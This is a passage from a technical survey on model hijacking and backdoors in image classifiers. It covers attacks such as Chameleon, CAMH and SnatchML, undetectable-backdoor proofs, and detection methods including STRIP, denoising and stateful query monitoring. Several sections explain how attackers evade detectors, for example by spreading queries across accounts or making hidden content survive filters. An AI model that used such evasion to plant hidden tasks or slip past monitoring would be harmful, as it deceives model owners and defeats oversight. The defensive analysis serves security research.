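A model's overall accuracy can stay high even when it gets most of one class wrong. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 training labels (0.5%) from "truck" to "car" made a sound classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Only about 3% of the data were trucks, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points.

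The published utility figures for fused images are all overall averages. Suppose the half-point drop on CIFAR-10 came entirely from one class. Each class has 1,000 test images, so the 50 extra mistakes would lower that class's accuracy by 5 points. This is 3.4 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for the overall figure, and would stand out even after correcting for testing ten classes. Hijacking might well affect some classes more than others. The Yelp attack uses only five of the ten labels, so a model that confuses clean photographs with fused ones should make most of its extra mistakes by choosing one of those five.

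An owner with several reference models could also count a suspect model's mistakes on the easy images. Suppose clean models get each of 8,000 images in a 10,000-image test set right 99.9% of the time. A new clean model should then make about 8 mistakes on those 8,000, give or take 3, because errors on different images are nearly independent. A suspect model with 30 mistakes would be very unusual, although the 22 extra mistakes would lower its accuracy on the full test set by 0.22 points. Nobody has published such a test on a hijacked model.

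### CAMH and the Camouflage Ratio

In CAMH, the attacker trains the model, so the hijacked model may be the only one the customer ever sees. He and colleagues train an ordinary classifier together with a small extra layer, which turns the classifier's output scores into scores for the hidden task, and a fixed pattern of noise, which the attacker adds to every hijacking image. The attacker keeps both the layer and the noise pattern. Training alternates between the owner's task and the hidden one.

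The extra layer allows the hidden task to have more classes than the original task. For example, He and colleagues hid a traffic-sign task with 43 classes in a digit classifier with ten. But the attacker needs the full list of output scores (the logits), so the extra layer would be of little use if a service returned only the top label.

He and colleagues measure stealth with the Camouflage Ratio:

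$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the hijacked model on the original task}}{\text{accuracy of a clean model on the original task}}$$

The hijacked model's accuracy on its original task was about 98% or more of a clean model's for every dataset. For a traffic-sign model with a hidden house-number task, the ratio was 99.49%, with accuracy falling from 92.7% to 92.2%. The model performed the hidden task with about 90% accuracy. When the two tasks were swapped, the ratio was 98.62%, and accuracy on house numbers fell from 95.5% to 94.2%. That 1.3-point drop is almost seven standard errors on the standard house-number test set of 26,032 images.

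A ratio close to 100% can therefore still mean an obvious difference, especially when the clean model is very accurate. He et al.'s clean ResNet-18 scores 99.22% on MNIST. A ratio of 98% would lower that to 97.2%, which means three and a half times as many mistakes. Their actual MNIST models did far better. The ratio was 99.93% for a ResNet-18 with house numbers hidden in it, or about seven extra mistakes in 10,000 images.

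Some ratios were above 100%. He and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation from the extra data, especially when the two datasets are similar. Random variation between runs would also push some ratios above 100% if the attack did no harm.

The customer can't calculate the ratio, because they don't know the clean accuracy. They can only check whether the model reaches the accuracy they asked for, and He and colleagues expect hijacked models to pass that check.

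### Sending the suspected inputs

An owner who suspects a particular hidden task could test for it. If a photograph classifier might also be classifying digits, the owner can send it plain MNIST digits. This would catch an attacker who used no disguise. A CIFAR-10 model that Salem and colleagues trained on both photographs and plain digits classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

The test fails against Chameleon. The hijacked models scored about 10% on plain digits, no better than guessing. When Adverse Chameleon hid the CelebA task in a CIFAR-10 model, the model scored below 20% on undisguised faces. Salem and colleagues had required this of a successful attack. The scores are probably low because the models learned to respond to features that the Camouflager adds to photographs and that plain digits lack.

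These scores depend on the attacker's table, which pairs each digit with a label. If a model labelled every 3 a frog and every 7 a ship, but the table paired them differently, it would score badly even though someone could work out the digit from its answers. An owner doesn't know the table, so they would have to look for any link between digits and labels. But a clean photograph classifier probably also gives different labels to a thin 1 and a round 0, so a link would be weak evidence of hijacking.

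The owner could test the model better with fused digits from a Camouflager they trained themselves. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a hijacked model may not respond to images from one whose weights differ from the attacker's. But two Camouflagers trained against the same public feature extractor may produce similar features.

### A second network behind a secret key

Some researchers have tried to prove that no test could find a hidden task. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, start from the test just described. If someone trains one network on two tasks in the ordinary way, an inspector who guesses the second task can check for it. Their method puts the second task behind a secret key:

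1. The key generates a permutation, which is a rule for shuffling the weights in each layer.
2. The network *h* learns the public task with its weights in the normal order.
3. The shuffled network $h_\pi$, which has the same weights in a different order, learns the secret task at the same time. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.
4. The receiver gets the network, uses the key to shuffle its weights and runs the secret task.

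Hiding a second task in a model barely lowers its accuracy on the public one. A ResNet-50 scored 94.45% on CIFAR-10 with no hidden task, 94.33% with CIFAR-100 hidden and 94.00% with traffic signs hidden. Runs varied by about 0.1 points, so the 0.45-point drop with traffic signs is probably real, but an inspector would need clean reference models to notice it.

Guo and colleagues assume that the inspector knows the method, both tasks and all the weights, but not the key. The inspector has to decide whether any permutation brings the loss on the secret task below a threshold *L*. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The inspector also can't try every permutation, since a single layer of a ResNet-50 can have more than 10<sup>152,000</sup> of them.

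The proof does not show that a permutation is hard to find in networks that people actually train. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the ones in the proof are specially built linear models. Finding a permutation would also not prove that anyone had planted a network. Guo and colleagues shuffled the weights of a clean CIFAR-100 network to resemble a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible, and got 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a threshold of 90% accuracy would produce false alarms.

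An inspector might also detect the hidden network without finding the permutation. Guo and colleagues warn that batch normalisation, a common component, would need a separate set of stored numbers for each key, which an inspector could easily spot. They suggest other components that avoid this.

The result does not apply to hijacking by poisoned data, where the attacker only contributes pictures and sends queries. The method requires control of the training and a receiver who holds the weights and can shuffle them.

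### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a stricter definition. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a malicious trainer's model from that of an honest trainer using the same kind of data noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only send inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, it also has the complete model, including the weights.

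Their black-box construction can put a backdoor in any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and, if it is, sets the output. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Someone who inspects the model's code might still see the signature checker.

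The white-box constructions cover only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The malicious trainer uses the honest algorithm and data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern in the first kind would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof for the second kind assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

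Neither construction uses poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because existing defences find traces of poisoned examples in a network's features. Under their definition, even a simple accuracy test counts as an attempt at detection, and the Adverse Chameleon attack that lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points would fail it.

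The results matter more for attackers who control the training, as in CAMH. Because the signature checker can set any output, such an attacker could in principle make the checker return a second network's answer, and no black-box test on clean images would then find the hidden task.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender against poisoned data. It considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, anyone with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

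Kaneko tested this on four language models with two rules for lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. The attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's learned it with 85% to 93%. The other rule mixed all 16 positions with secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

Hijacking seems to fit this setting, because the attacker makes the training images and the later queries with the same Blender and labels them by the hidden task. The proof covers yes-or-no rules, but the argument should carry over to several classes. A defender who obtained a few thousand labelled fused images could then learn what the hidden task is. But Kaneko's result needs examples to reconstruct a rule, so it doesn't help an owner who has no fused images and doesn't know there is anything to look for.

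### A second task without any tampering

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, describe a kind of hijacking that needs no access to training. The attacker collects at least one labelled reference example for each class of the second task and runs these through a clean model. To classify a new input *x*, the attacker runs it through the same model and picks the label of the closest reference:

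$$\hat{y}(x) = y_p, \quad p = \arg\min_i \; \delta\big(z(x_i), z(x)\big)$$

Here *z* is the model's list of output scores, or its internal features if the attacker can see them; $x_i$ are the reference examples, with labels $y_i$; and δ is a distance measure.

This worked best when the two tasks were related. Two of the four emotion-recognition models tested could identify which of 40 people was in a picture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The output scores of a model trained to estimate age from faces gave the right ethnic group, out of five, 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 75% for a model trained openly on both tasks.

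It also worked to some extent on unrelated tasks. Models trained to classify heartbeats identified spoken digits 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An ImageNet model did very well on MNIST, but the model may have contributed little, because matching raw pixels against the full MNIST training set already labels about 95% of digits correctly. Ghorbel and colleagues also found that images of the same digit clustered in the features of a network with random weights. They suggest that any large network preserves enough differences between inputs for this kind of matching, and that spare capacity helps it capture details its own task doesn't need.

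Comparing the model with a clean reference model can't reveal this attack, because the hijacked model is itself clean. The attack also makes the others harder to detect, since an owner who finds that a model's output scores predict some second task can't conclude that anyone trained the model for that task. Returning only the top label would remove most of what an outside attacker needs, but it wouldn't help when the attacker owns the model. Ghorbel and colleagues give the example of a company that buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor, runs it unmodified on security cameras and secretly uses its outputs to track minorities.

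## Whether fused queries can be caught when the model is in use

The owner can store all queries, including the attacker's fused images, and see the probability the model gives every label, even if customers receive only the top label. A pixel detector like those used against steganography could scan the queries, and the owner can also check how the model responds to them.

### How sure the model is

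Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. If the model gives label *i* the probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives a photograph a 98% chance of being a dog, 1% a cat and 1% a horse, the entropy is 0.16 bits. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 1.49 bits. With ten labels, the entropy is highest when all ten are equally likely, at 3.32 bits.

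Salem and colleagues plotted the entropy of predictions from two hijacked CIFAR-10 models, one with MNIST hidden in it and one with CelebA. The distributions for clean and fused images overlapped for both models, so they expected any entropy threshold to flag many clean images. The overlap is unsurprising, because training pushes the model towards confident answers on both clean and fused images.

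They also object that an owner would need fused images to choose a threshold. This is only partly true, because an owner can set the threshold at the value that 1% of clean images exceed, which fixes the false positive rate at 1%. But the owner can't tell from clean images how many fused images the threshold would catch, or whether their entropy is unusually high or low.

A plot also doesn't show how useful the remaining difference is. Suppose the two entropy distributions were bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. They would overlap heavily, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch only 9% of fused queries. But the AUC would be 0.76, and the average entropy of 100 fused queries would be ten standard errors from the average for 100 clean ones. An owner could then judge a whole account by its average, provided that honest customers' averages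 don't vary much. Salem and colleagues report no AUC, so the real gap is unknown.

The labels that share the probability might be more revealing. If the table in the Yelp attack follows the order of CIFAR-10's labels, 2 stars is "automobile" and 3 stars is "bird". A review that could plausibly get either rating would then split the model's probability between a car and a bird, and few clean photographs would do that. An attacker could avoid this by pairing neighbouring ratings with labels that models often confuse, such as "cat" and "dog". Nobody seems to have tested this clue.

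### Blending the query with other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use entropy differently, in a test for backdoor triggers:

1. Take the incoming query and make 100 copies.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture, so that both show through.
3. Run all the blends through the model and compute the entropy of each prediction.
4. Average the 100 entropies and flag the query if the average is below a threshold.

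When a clean photograph of a dog is blended with other pictures, the model's predictions should become uncertain and vary with the picture blended in. If the photograph contains a backdoor trigger, they should stay the same, because the trigger determines the label whatever else is in the picture. In one example, Gao and colleagues used a model that had learned to label any digit with a small white square as a 7. When they blended an 8 that had the square with other digits, the model still predicted 7.

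STRIP sets its detection threshold from clean images alone. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean queries had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 gave a false positive rate of 1%. None of the 2,000 queries with a trigger scored above 0.00000001, so STRIP caught them all. It also worked when the trigger was 90% transparent, and when each of ten triggers had its own target label. This suggests that faint traces and multiple target labels, both typical of hijacking, are not enough to defeat STRIP.

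The model has to read the hidden content in a fused image, and laying another picture on top can garble that content. When Shi and colleagues ran STRIP on an Osmosis Distillation attack with MNIST hidden in CIFAR-10, the entropies of the fused images closely overlapped those of benign images. They attribute the overlap to blending, which destroys the fine detail that the hidden task depends on.

By their description, they blended the distilled training images, not the fused queries an attacker would send later. The model also learns its original task from those images, so they may behave more like clean pictures than a fused query would.

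Even a perfect overlap on real queries would show only that STRIP fails against this attack. STRIP flags images for which the model's answers are too stable, so it passes any image whose answers vary normally, regardless of other traces. It can also miss ordinary backdoors. *MISA* (2021) reports traffic-sign and clothing models for which no threshold separates clean images from those with a trigger. In some cases, images with a trigger in the main part of the picture had higher entropy than clean ones.

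If Shi and colleagues are right that the hidden content is fragile, an owner should look for answers that change too easily. A mild alteration that leaves the dog in a clean image recognisable might destroy the digit hidden in a fused image of a dog and change its label from "airplane" to "dog".

### Denoising every query

Salem and colleagues tried to remove the hidden content from each query before it reached the hijacked model. They passed every query through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, which they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. An autoencoder trained this way learns to reproduce what photographs normally contain and tends to lose anything else.

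The defence cut the attack success rate from 99% to 11.1% for MNIST and from 73.7% to 18.4% for CelebA. Random guessing would give 10% and 12.5%, respectively. But the defence also cut accuracy on clean images by 37.2 points for the model with MNIST hidden in it and by 41.6 points for the one with CelebA. A classifier that was right nearly nine times in ten would be right only about half the time, so no owner would use this defence on every query.

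Gentler filters reduce accuracy much less. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) tested several on a clean CIFAR-10 model as a way to undo the small changes in adversarial examples. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, non-local means averages similar patches from around the picture, and reducing the colour depth leaves fewer brightness levels. The last column of the table gives the drop in accuracy, and at least that share of clean images changed label.

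| Filter | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 autoencoder, CelebA hidden | 85.9% | 44.3% | 41.6 |
| 2022 autoencoder, MNIST hidden | 89.2% | 52.0% | 37.2 |
| Median smoothing (2 × 2 pixels) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 5.6 |
| Non-local means | 94.8% | 91.2% | 3.7 |
| 16 brightness levels | 94.8% | 93.1% | 1.7 |
| 32 brightness levels | 94.8% | 94.6% | 0.3 |

No published study has tested any of the gentler filters on fused images. They may leave the hidden content readable, because a filter that preserves more of the photograph can also preserve more of that content.

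Defences that use newer image generators still reduce accuracy. *ODPure* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts each picture given to an object detector, then restores it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Corruption alone cut the detector's accuracy score from 78.3% to 42.8%, and restoration raised it only to 51.5%.

### Comparing the answers before and after

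An owner can mostly avoid this drawback by returning the model's original answer and using the denoised copy only as a check. If the two answers differ, the system raises an alarm.

The 2022 figures put bounds on how well this alarm would have worked. With MNIST hidden in the model, 99% of fused queries got the attacker's label before denoising and 11.1% after it, so denoising changed the label of at least 88%. It must also have changed the label of between 37% and 59% of clean images. The alarm would have beaten guessing, but if one query in 10,000 were fused, at best one alarm in about 3,700 would be correct. For CelebA, denoising changed the label of at least 55% of fused queries and between 42% and 70% of clean ones, so the alarm may not have beaten guessing.

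Comparing all the probabilities gives a finer score than checking whether the top label changed. Feature squeezing adds up the absolute differences:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \lvert p_i(x) - p_i(x') \rvert$$

Here $x$ is the query and $x'$ is the filtered copy. The score ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common. A clean image of a dog would score about 0.08 if the model's certainty fell from 92% to 88%, while a fused image would score close to 1.9 if its prediction changed from 98% "airplane" to 95% "dog".

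*MagNet* (2017) makes a similar comparison with an autoencoder. It sets the threshold to keep the false positive rate on clean images below a chosen limit. Very confident predictions can hide a difference, so MagNet first softens the probabilities. Its CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three small layers and never shrinks the image, so it may damage the image less than the one from 2022 does.

The best published result for this kind of check comes from work on adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), feature squeezing correctly told clean images from adversarial ones 99.74% of the time on a set with equal numbers of each, which means a false positive rate of at most 0.52%. But those attackers didn't know about the check, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* also shows that attackers who do know about it can make images for which the model gives the same answer with and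 without squeezing.

Hijackers would find it harder to adapt to a filter than people making adversarial examples, who can adjust each example after learning which filter the owner uses. A hijacker has to choose a Blender before the victim trains the model, and later queries need to carry the traces that the model has learned from that Blender. The owner can pick or change the filter after training.

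An attacker could train the Blender so that its hidden content survives many filters, much as Zhu and colleagues trained versions of HiDDeN to survive blurring and compression. This would probably require larger changes to the container, which people or pixel detectors might notice. Hidden content that survives strong filtering might also survive blending, in which case STRIP would start to work. It is an open question how much success an attacker would have to give up to pass all these checks.

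Tests on poisoned inputs are less encouraging than those on adversarial examples. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) compares ways of catching backdoor queries and finds that reconstructing the picture becomes error-prone with complex images. In one case, it caught only 7% of backdoor queries. *DataElixir* (2023) applies reconstruction to training images. It repeatedly adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, and tracks the label that the backdoored model gives at each step. If the label changes from the attacker's class to the true one, the image is probably poisoned. The same check could run on queries, where the label of a fused dog should change from "airplane" to "dog" if the denoising removes the hidden content first.

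### Several queries from one account

A high false positive rate matters less if the owner combines the alarms for each account. Suppose a customer sends 100 images and the owner counts how many change label after passing through the 2022 autoencoder. An attacker with MNIST hidden in the model would average at least 88 label changes, and an honest customer at most 59. If the images were independent, a threshold of 80 would catch the attacker about 99% of the time and flag fewer than one honest customer in 100,000.

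Real customers vary more than this. Someone who uploads blurry photographs might trigger the alarm on nearly every image, so the owner would have to measure how much honest accounts differ before relying on the count.

The owner can also look for repeated containers. If the Yelp attacker picks from the 100 containers at random, one will repeat after about 13 queries on average, and after 1,000 queries each will have appeared about ten times. Using fewer containers makes repeats more common and weakens the attack. With CelebA hidden in CIFAR-10, Salem and colleagues got an attack success rate of 44.7% with ten containers, 60.5% with 100 and 73.7% with 1,000.

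The closest test of such monitoring is *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022). To reprogram a model without access to its weights, an attacker sends many almost identical queries and watches how the scores change. The detector stores each account's queries as short lists of features and flags a new query if its average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones is below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues set this threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

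When the attacker used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to sort skin lesions, building the program took 51,480 queries and set off 980 alarms. The detector clears its memory after each alarm, so at most 1,009 alarms were possible. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs almost a thousand accounts. Preparing the program on a different network first cut the totals to 4,680 queries and 78 alarms, with nearly the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

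This detector would need changes to catch hijacking, because it catches the queries that build a program and a hijacker sends none of those. A hijacker using 100 containers could also send several thousand queries before any photograph had 50 near-copies in memory. An owner could compare each query with fewer neighbours, but then innocent repeats would cause more false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare single queries because benign queries can also look alike.

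Stills from a security camera are one example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, handle them by adding a second check for a pattern over time in the model's probabilities. The pattern appears when someone searches for an adversarial example, because they choose each query in response to earlier answers, but it doesn't appear with camera stills. With both checks, the true positive rate reached 1.00 and the false positive rate was at most 0.06, compared with 0.42 for another detector.

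That second check would probably miss a hijacker, who sends one review after another without reacting to the answers. A better check for hijacking would be whether near-copies get different labels. Ordinary near-copies, such as frames of the same empty car park, should nearly always get the same label. If the five ratings are equally common, two reviews hidden in the same dog photograph will have different ratings about 80% of the time. When they do, the model will usually give the two images different labels. No published test seems to apply this check to queries.

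An unusual mix of answers might also reveal fused queries. In the Yelp attack, an account could send pictures of all ten classes and almost never get the answer "ship" or "truck", because neither label stands for a rating. The mix of labels alone would be weak evidence, because an honest user who mostly sends pictures of birds would also rarely get those answers. The owner would have to compare the answers with the pictures, perhaps using a second classifier from a trusted source. A hidden digit task uses all ten labels, so none would be missing from the answers.

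### Spreading the queries over many accounts

An attacker with many accounts can defeat any detector that examines each account separately. Two papers by the same group measured this for model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers to many queries. Both tested PRADA, a detector that checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow the pattern expected of normal use.

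In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues sent 2,500 attack queries to a digit classifier. When all the queries came from one account, the detector PRADA caught 46.2% of them with no false alarms. When they were spread across 400 accounts, it caught none, because each account sent only six or seven queries and PRADA only tests an account after 50. Pooling the queries from all accounts raised the detection rate to 83.1%, again with no false alarms. The attacker then mixed in ordinary images until they made up 99% of the traffic. PRADA still flagged 99.3% of the attack queries, but only 1% of its alarms were correct, so it was flagging nearly everything.

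*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) checks each query separately, using a network that estimates how probable an image is under the owner's training data. It caught 96.5% of the queries from one stealing attack, whether they came from one account or 100, while PRADA's detection rate fell from 84% with one account to zero with 100. FlowGuard also flagged 17% of clean images. The attack's queries were synthetic images generated from noise. Fused images look like photographs, so they would probably be harder to catch this way.

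Searching for repeated containers should hold up better than PRADA if the owner pools the queries from all accounts. Suppose a hijacker splits 1,000 queries evenly among 100 accounts and picks each query's container at random from 100 photographs. About 37% of the accounts will contain a repeat, and the hijacker can avoid these repeats by planning which account gets which photograph. But each photograph will still appear about ten times in the pooled queries. Mixing in ordinary pictures doesn't make the copies less alike, although a larger pool will contain more innocent matches.

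Blacklight, an existing detector, searches across accounts by comparing short fingerprints of each image, which is faster than comparing pixels. Lee and colleagues evaded it with similar queries that had different fingerprints. They suggest adding secret randomness to the fingerprints so that attackers can't plan around them. If the hidden task still works in photographs that the model never saw during training, hijackers could also use a new container for every query, which would leave no copies to find.

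All the methods that combine queries work only if the attacker sends many queries. They are therefore better suited to stopping parasitic computing, which is worthwhile only in volume, than to preventing the liability harm.

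## How the size of the hidden task affects detectability

A small hidden task might be easier to conceal than a large one, but size can mean several things. It can be the amount of information in each fused image, which matters most for pixel detection, or the number of fused images in the training set, which matters to a curator. It can also be the share of the network's capacity that the task uses, which could affect the model's accuracy on clean images.

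### How many bits the label takes

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the least information that a fused image must carry. Suppose the hidden task has *K* equally common classes and the model gets a share *e* of the fused images wrong. On average, each image must then carry at least

$$I \ge \log_2 K - H(e) - e \log_2 (K - 1)$$

bits about its class, where $H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1 - e) \log_2 (1 - e)$. The first term is the cost of naming the class without error, and the other two are what the attacker saves by tolerating mistakes. For Sogou news in CIFAR-10, with five topics and 6% errors, the result is 2.32 − 0.33 − 0.12 = 1.87 bits.

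| Hidden task | Classes | ASR | Least information per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp in CIFAR-10 | 5 | 68% | 0.8 bits |
| Sogou in CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94% | 1.9 bits |
| Osmosis Distillation, 10 classes | 10 | 96% | 3.0 bits |
| MNIST in CIFAR-10 (Chameleon) | 10 | 99% | 3.2 bits |
| Osmosis Distillation, 100 classes | 100 | 64% | 3.3 bits |

(The table omits the CelebA task because its classes are very unequal in size.)

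The 100-class task has the lowest success rate in the table but needs the most information, because picking the right class out of 100 is harder than out of ten.

Steganography programs hide far more data. A colour picture hidden in another of the same size takes 24 bits per pixel, or 24,576 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, which is nearly 8,000 times the 3.2 bits needed for the MNIST task. The real gap is smaller, because pictures can be compressed and the receiver recovers only an approximate copy, but still very large.

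In principle, someone could hide a few bits in an image almost undetectably. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and 1,023 of them can be numbered in binary from 1 to 1,023. Combining the numbers of all the pixels with odd brightness by exclusive-or, which puts a 1 in each position where an odd number of them have a 1, gives a ten-digit binary number. Changing one well-chosen pixel by one grey level can turn this result into any other ten-digit binary number, so a single change hides ten bits.

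A hijacker can't use this trick because the victim network would have to learn the exclusive-or rule from examples, and networks are bad at learning such rules. In Kaneko's tests on language models, no model learned the rule that mixed all 16 positions of a list.

### Why fused images carry more than the label

Unlike the sender of a secret message, who knows what it says, a hijacker usually doesn't know the rating of the review they send, which is why they use the model. They can't encode the rating alone, so they have to encode features from which the model can predict it.

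If the hijacker did know the rating, they could send an unaltered photograph of an airplane for every 1-star review. The model would almost always answer "airplane", and no detector could find anything wrong with the pixels, but the model would have contributed nothing to the hidden task. In general, the more work the hijacker does in advance, the less information each picture has to carry.

In the Yelp attack, most of the work of predicting ratings is done in advance, because the attacker's BERT has been fine-tuned on Yelp ratings. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell significantly, and adding more fused images did not make up for it. They also tried giving the Blender only BERT's single summary token for each review instead of the features of every word. With two encoders, the success rate fell from 68% to 22%, but with one encoder it rose slightly.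 The one-encoder Blender can therefore work with a small part of the text features. The test measured only attack success rate and utility, so it is unknown whether this version's pictures were also harder to detect.

The semantic loss also fills the images with features the attacker doesn't need, and the choice of features affects how much useful information reaches the model. When Salem and colleagues replaced the MobileNetV2 feature extractor with MnasNet, the success rate for MNIST hidden in CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 80.7%. By Fano's inequality, the minimum information that reaches the model falls from 3.2 to 2.0 bits, though the Camouflager was still trained to reproduce many features.

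SADBench shows that a method can deliver little information and still be easy to detect. On ALASKA#2 covers, HiDDeN got 22% of the hidden bits wrong and never delivered a complete instruction, yet the StegNet detector had an AUC of 1.000 on its images. StegNet's AUC was 0.998 on images from CLPSTNet, which delivered 98% of its messages without error. A method can change an image a great deal while conveying little information, and the current hijacking attacks are probably inefficient in this way.

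### Cachin's measure of security

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a test between two hypotheses. Either an image comes from the distribution of clean images, $P_C$, or it comes from the distribution of images with hidden data, $P_S$. He measures security by the relative entropy between them:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

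If *D* is zero, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure. Otherwise, *D* limits how well any detector can perform. A detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction $2^{-D}$ of the altered images. It can catch at most 7% of them when *D* is 0.1 bits, half when *D* is 1 bit, and 97% when *D* is 5 bits.

The total variation distance similarly limits a detector's accuracy, but relative entropy has the advantage of adding up over independent images. If each fused query contributes 0.1 bits, 50 queries contribute 5 bits. An owner who could rarely identify one fused query with certainty might still identify the account that sent 50.

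Nobody has measured *D* for fused images. It would be hard to do directly, because it depends on the probability of every possible picture.

### The square root law

Suppose a sender changes a share ρ of an image's *N* pixels, and each change is slightly unnatural. Relative entropy is zero when ρ is zero and is never negative, so for small ρ it grows with ρ² instead of ρ. If the pixels are independent, the image's total relative entropy is proportional to *N*ρ². To keep that total fixed in larger images, the sender has to reduce ρ in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the number of changed pixels, ρ*N*, can grow only as √*N*.

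Under the square root law of steganography, an image with four times as many pixels can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). In *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný and colleagues adapted the law to single images from earlier results about hiding data across many files.

The number of hidden bits can grow a little faster than the number of changes, because the position of a change also carries information. In the exclusive-or trick, one change hid ten bits because there were 1,023 places to make it. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the general result: about √*n* changes can hide a message on the order of √*n* log *n* bits. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) writes this as a payload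 in bits per pixel for an image of width *w* and height *h*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{wh} \times \sqrt{wh} \times \log(wh)$$

Here *k* is a constant that sets the level of risk. By this formula, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph could hide about 11 times as many bits as a 32 by 32 one, although it has 49 times as many pixels. The same study warns against using the formula unchanged, because a smooth picture hides data much less safely than a highly textured one.

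The law also assumes that the sender can't imitate clean images perfectly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extend it to covers in which neighbouring pixels depend on each other, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*. They note that a perfectly secure system's capacity grows in proportion to the cover's size, but consider such systems unlikely for photographs because neither side knows the exact distribution of photographs.

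Under other assumptions, perfect security is possible. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieves it for simple random sources, without a secret shared between sender and receiver. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derives formulas for how much such systems can hide. In its simplest case, with binary data and a limit on the number of changes, requiring perfect security does not reduce capacity. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt" because researchers disagree about which models of steganography are realistic.

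Under the law, the safe payload grows with image size, while the label information stays at two or three bits because it depends on the number of classes. But a Blender's visual loss covers the whole image, and nothing in its training limits the number of pixels it changes. If it leaves the same faint noise on every pixel, the relative entropy grows in proportion to *N*, making larger images easier to detect. This would fit with Zeng and colleagues' finding that backdoor triggers were easier to separate in larger images.

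### Smaller payloads in SADBench

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of payload size. For three methods that hide pictures, they set the hidden picture to an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the cover's width and height, which correspond to 0.375, 1.5, 6 and 24 bits per pixel. For three methods that hide text, they sorted harmful instructions into four groups by length. At each size, they measured how well the receiver could recover the payload and how well detectors could find it.

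Larger payloads were generally harder to recover. The PSNR of DeepMIH's recovered pictures fell from 52.9 dB at the smallest size to 47.2 dB at the largest, and HiNet's fell from 39.8 to 36.8 dB. StegFormer's quality hardly changed. CLPSTNet recovered most text at every length, while FNNS and SteganoGAN did worse with longer instructions.

Sun and colleagues expect larger payloads to leave stronger traces, but their written analysis of this experiment covers only recovery. At 24 bits per pixel, detection could not improve, since StegNet's AUC on DeepMIH and HiNet was 1.000 with the same covers.

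Even the smallest hidden picture was large compared with what hijacking usually hides. At 0.375 bits per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image would carry 384 bits, which is 120 times what the MNIST task needs. The experiment therefore can't show how detectable a method is when it hides only a few bits.

### How many fused images the attack needs

Zhang and colleagues hid the Yelp task in CIFAR-10 using 2,500 to 10,000 fused images, or 5% to 17% of the combined training set. The attack success rate was below 60% with 2,500 images. It reached 68% with 5,000 and did not improve with more images, probably because an ordinary text classifier gets only about 69%.

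They consider 2,500 too few to hijack the model, but it may be plenty for an attacker who only wants to incriminate the owner.

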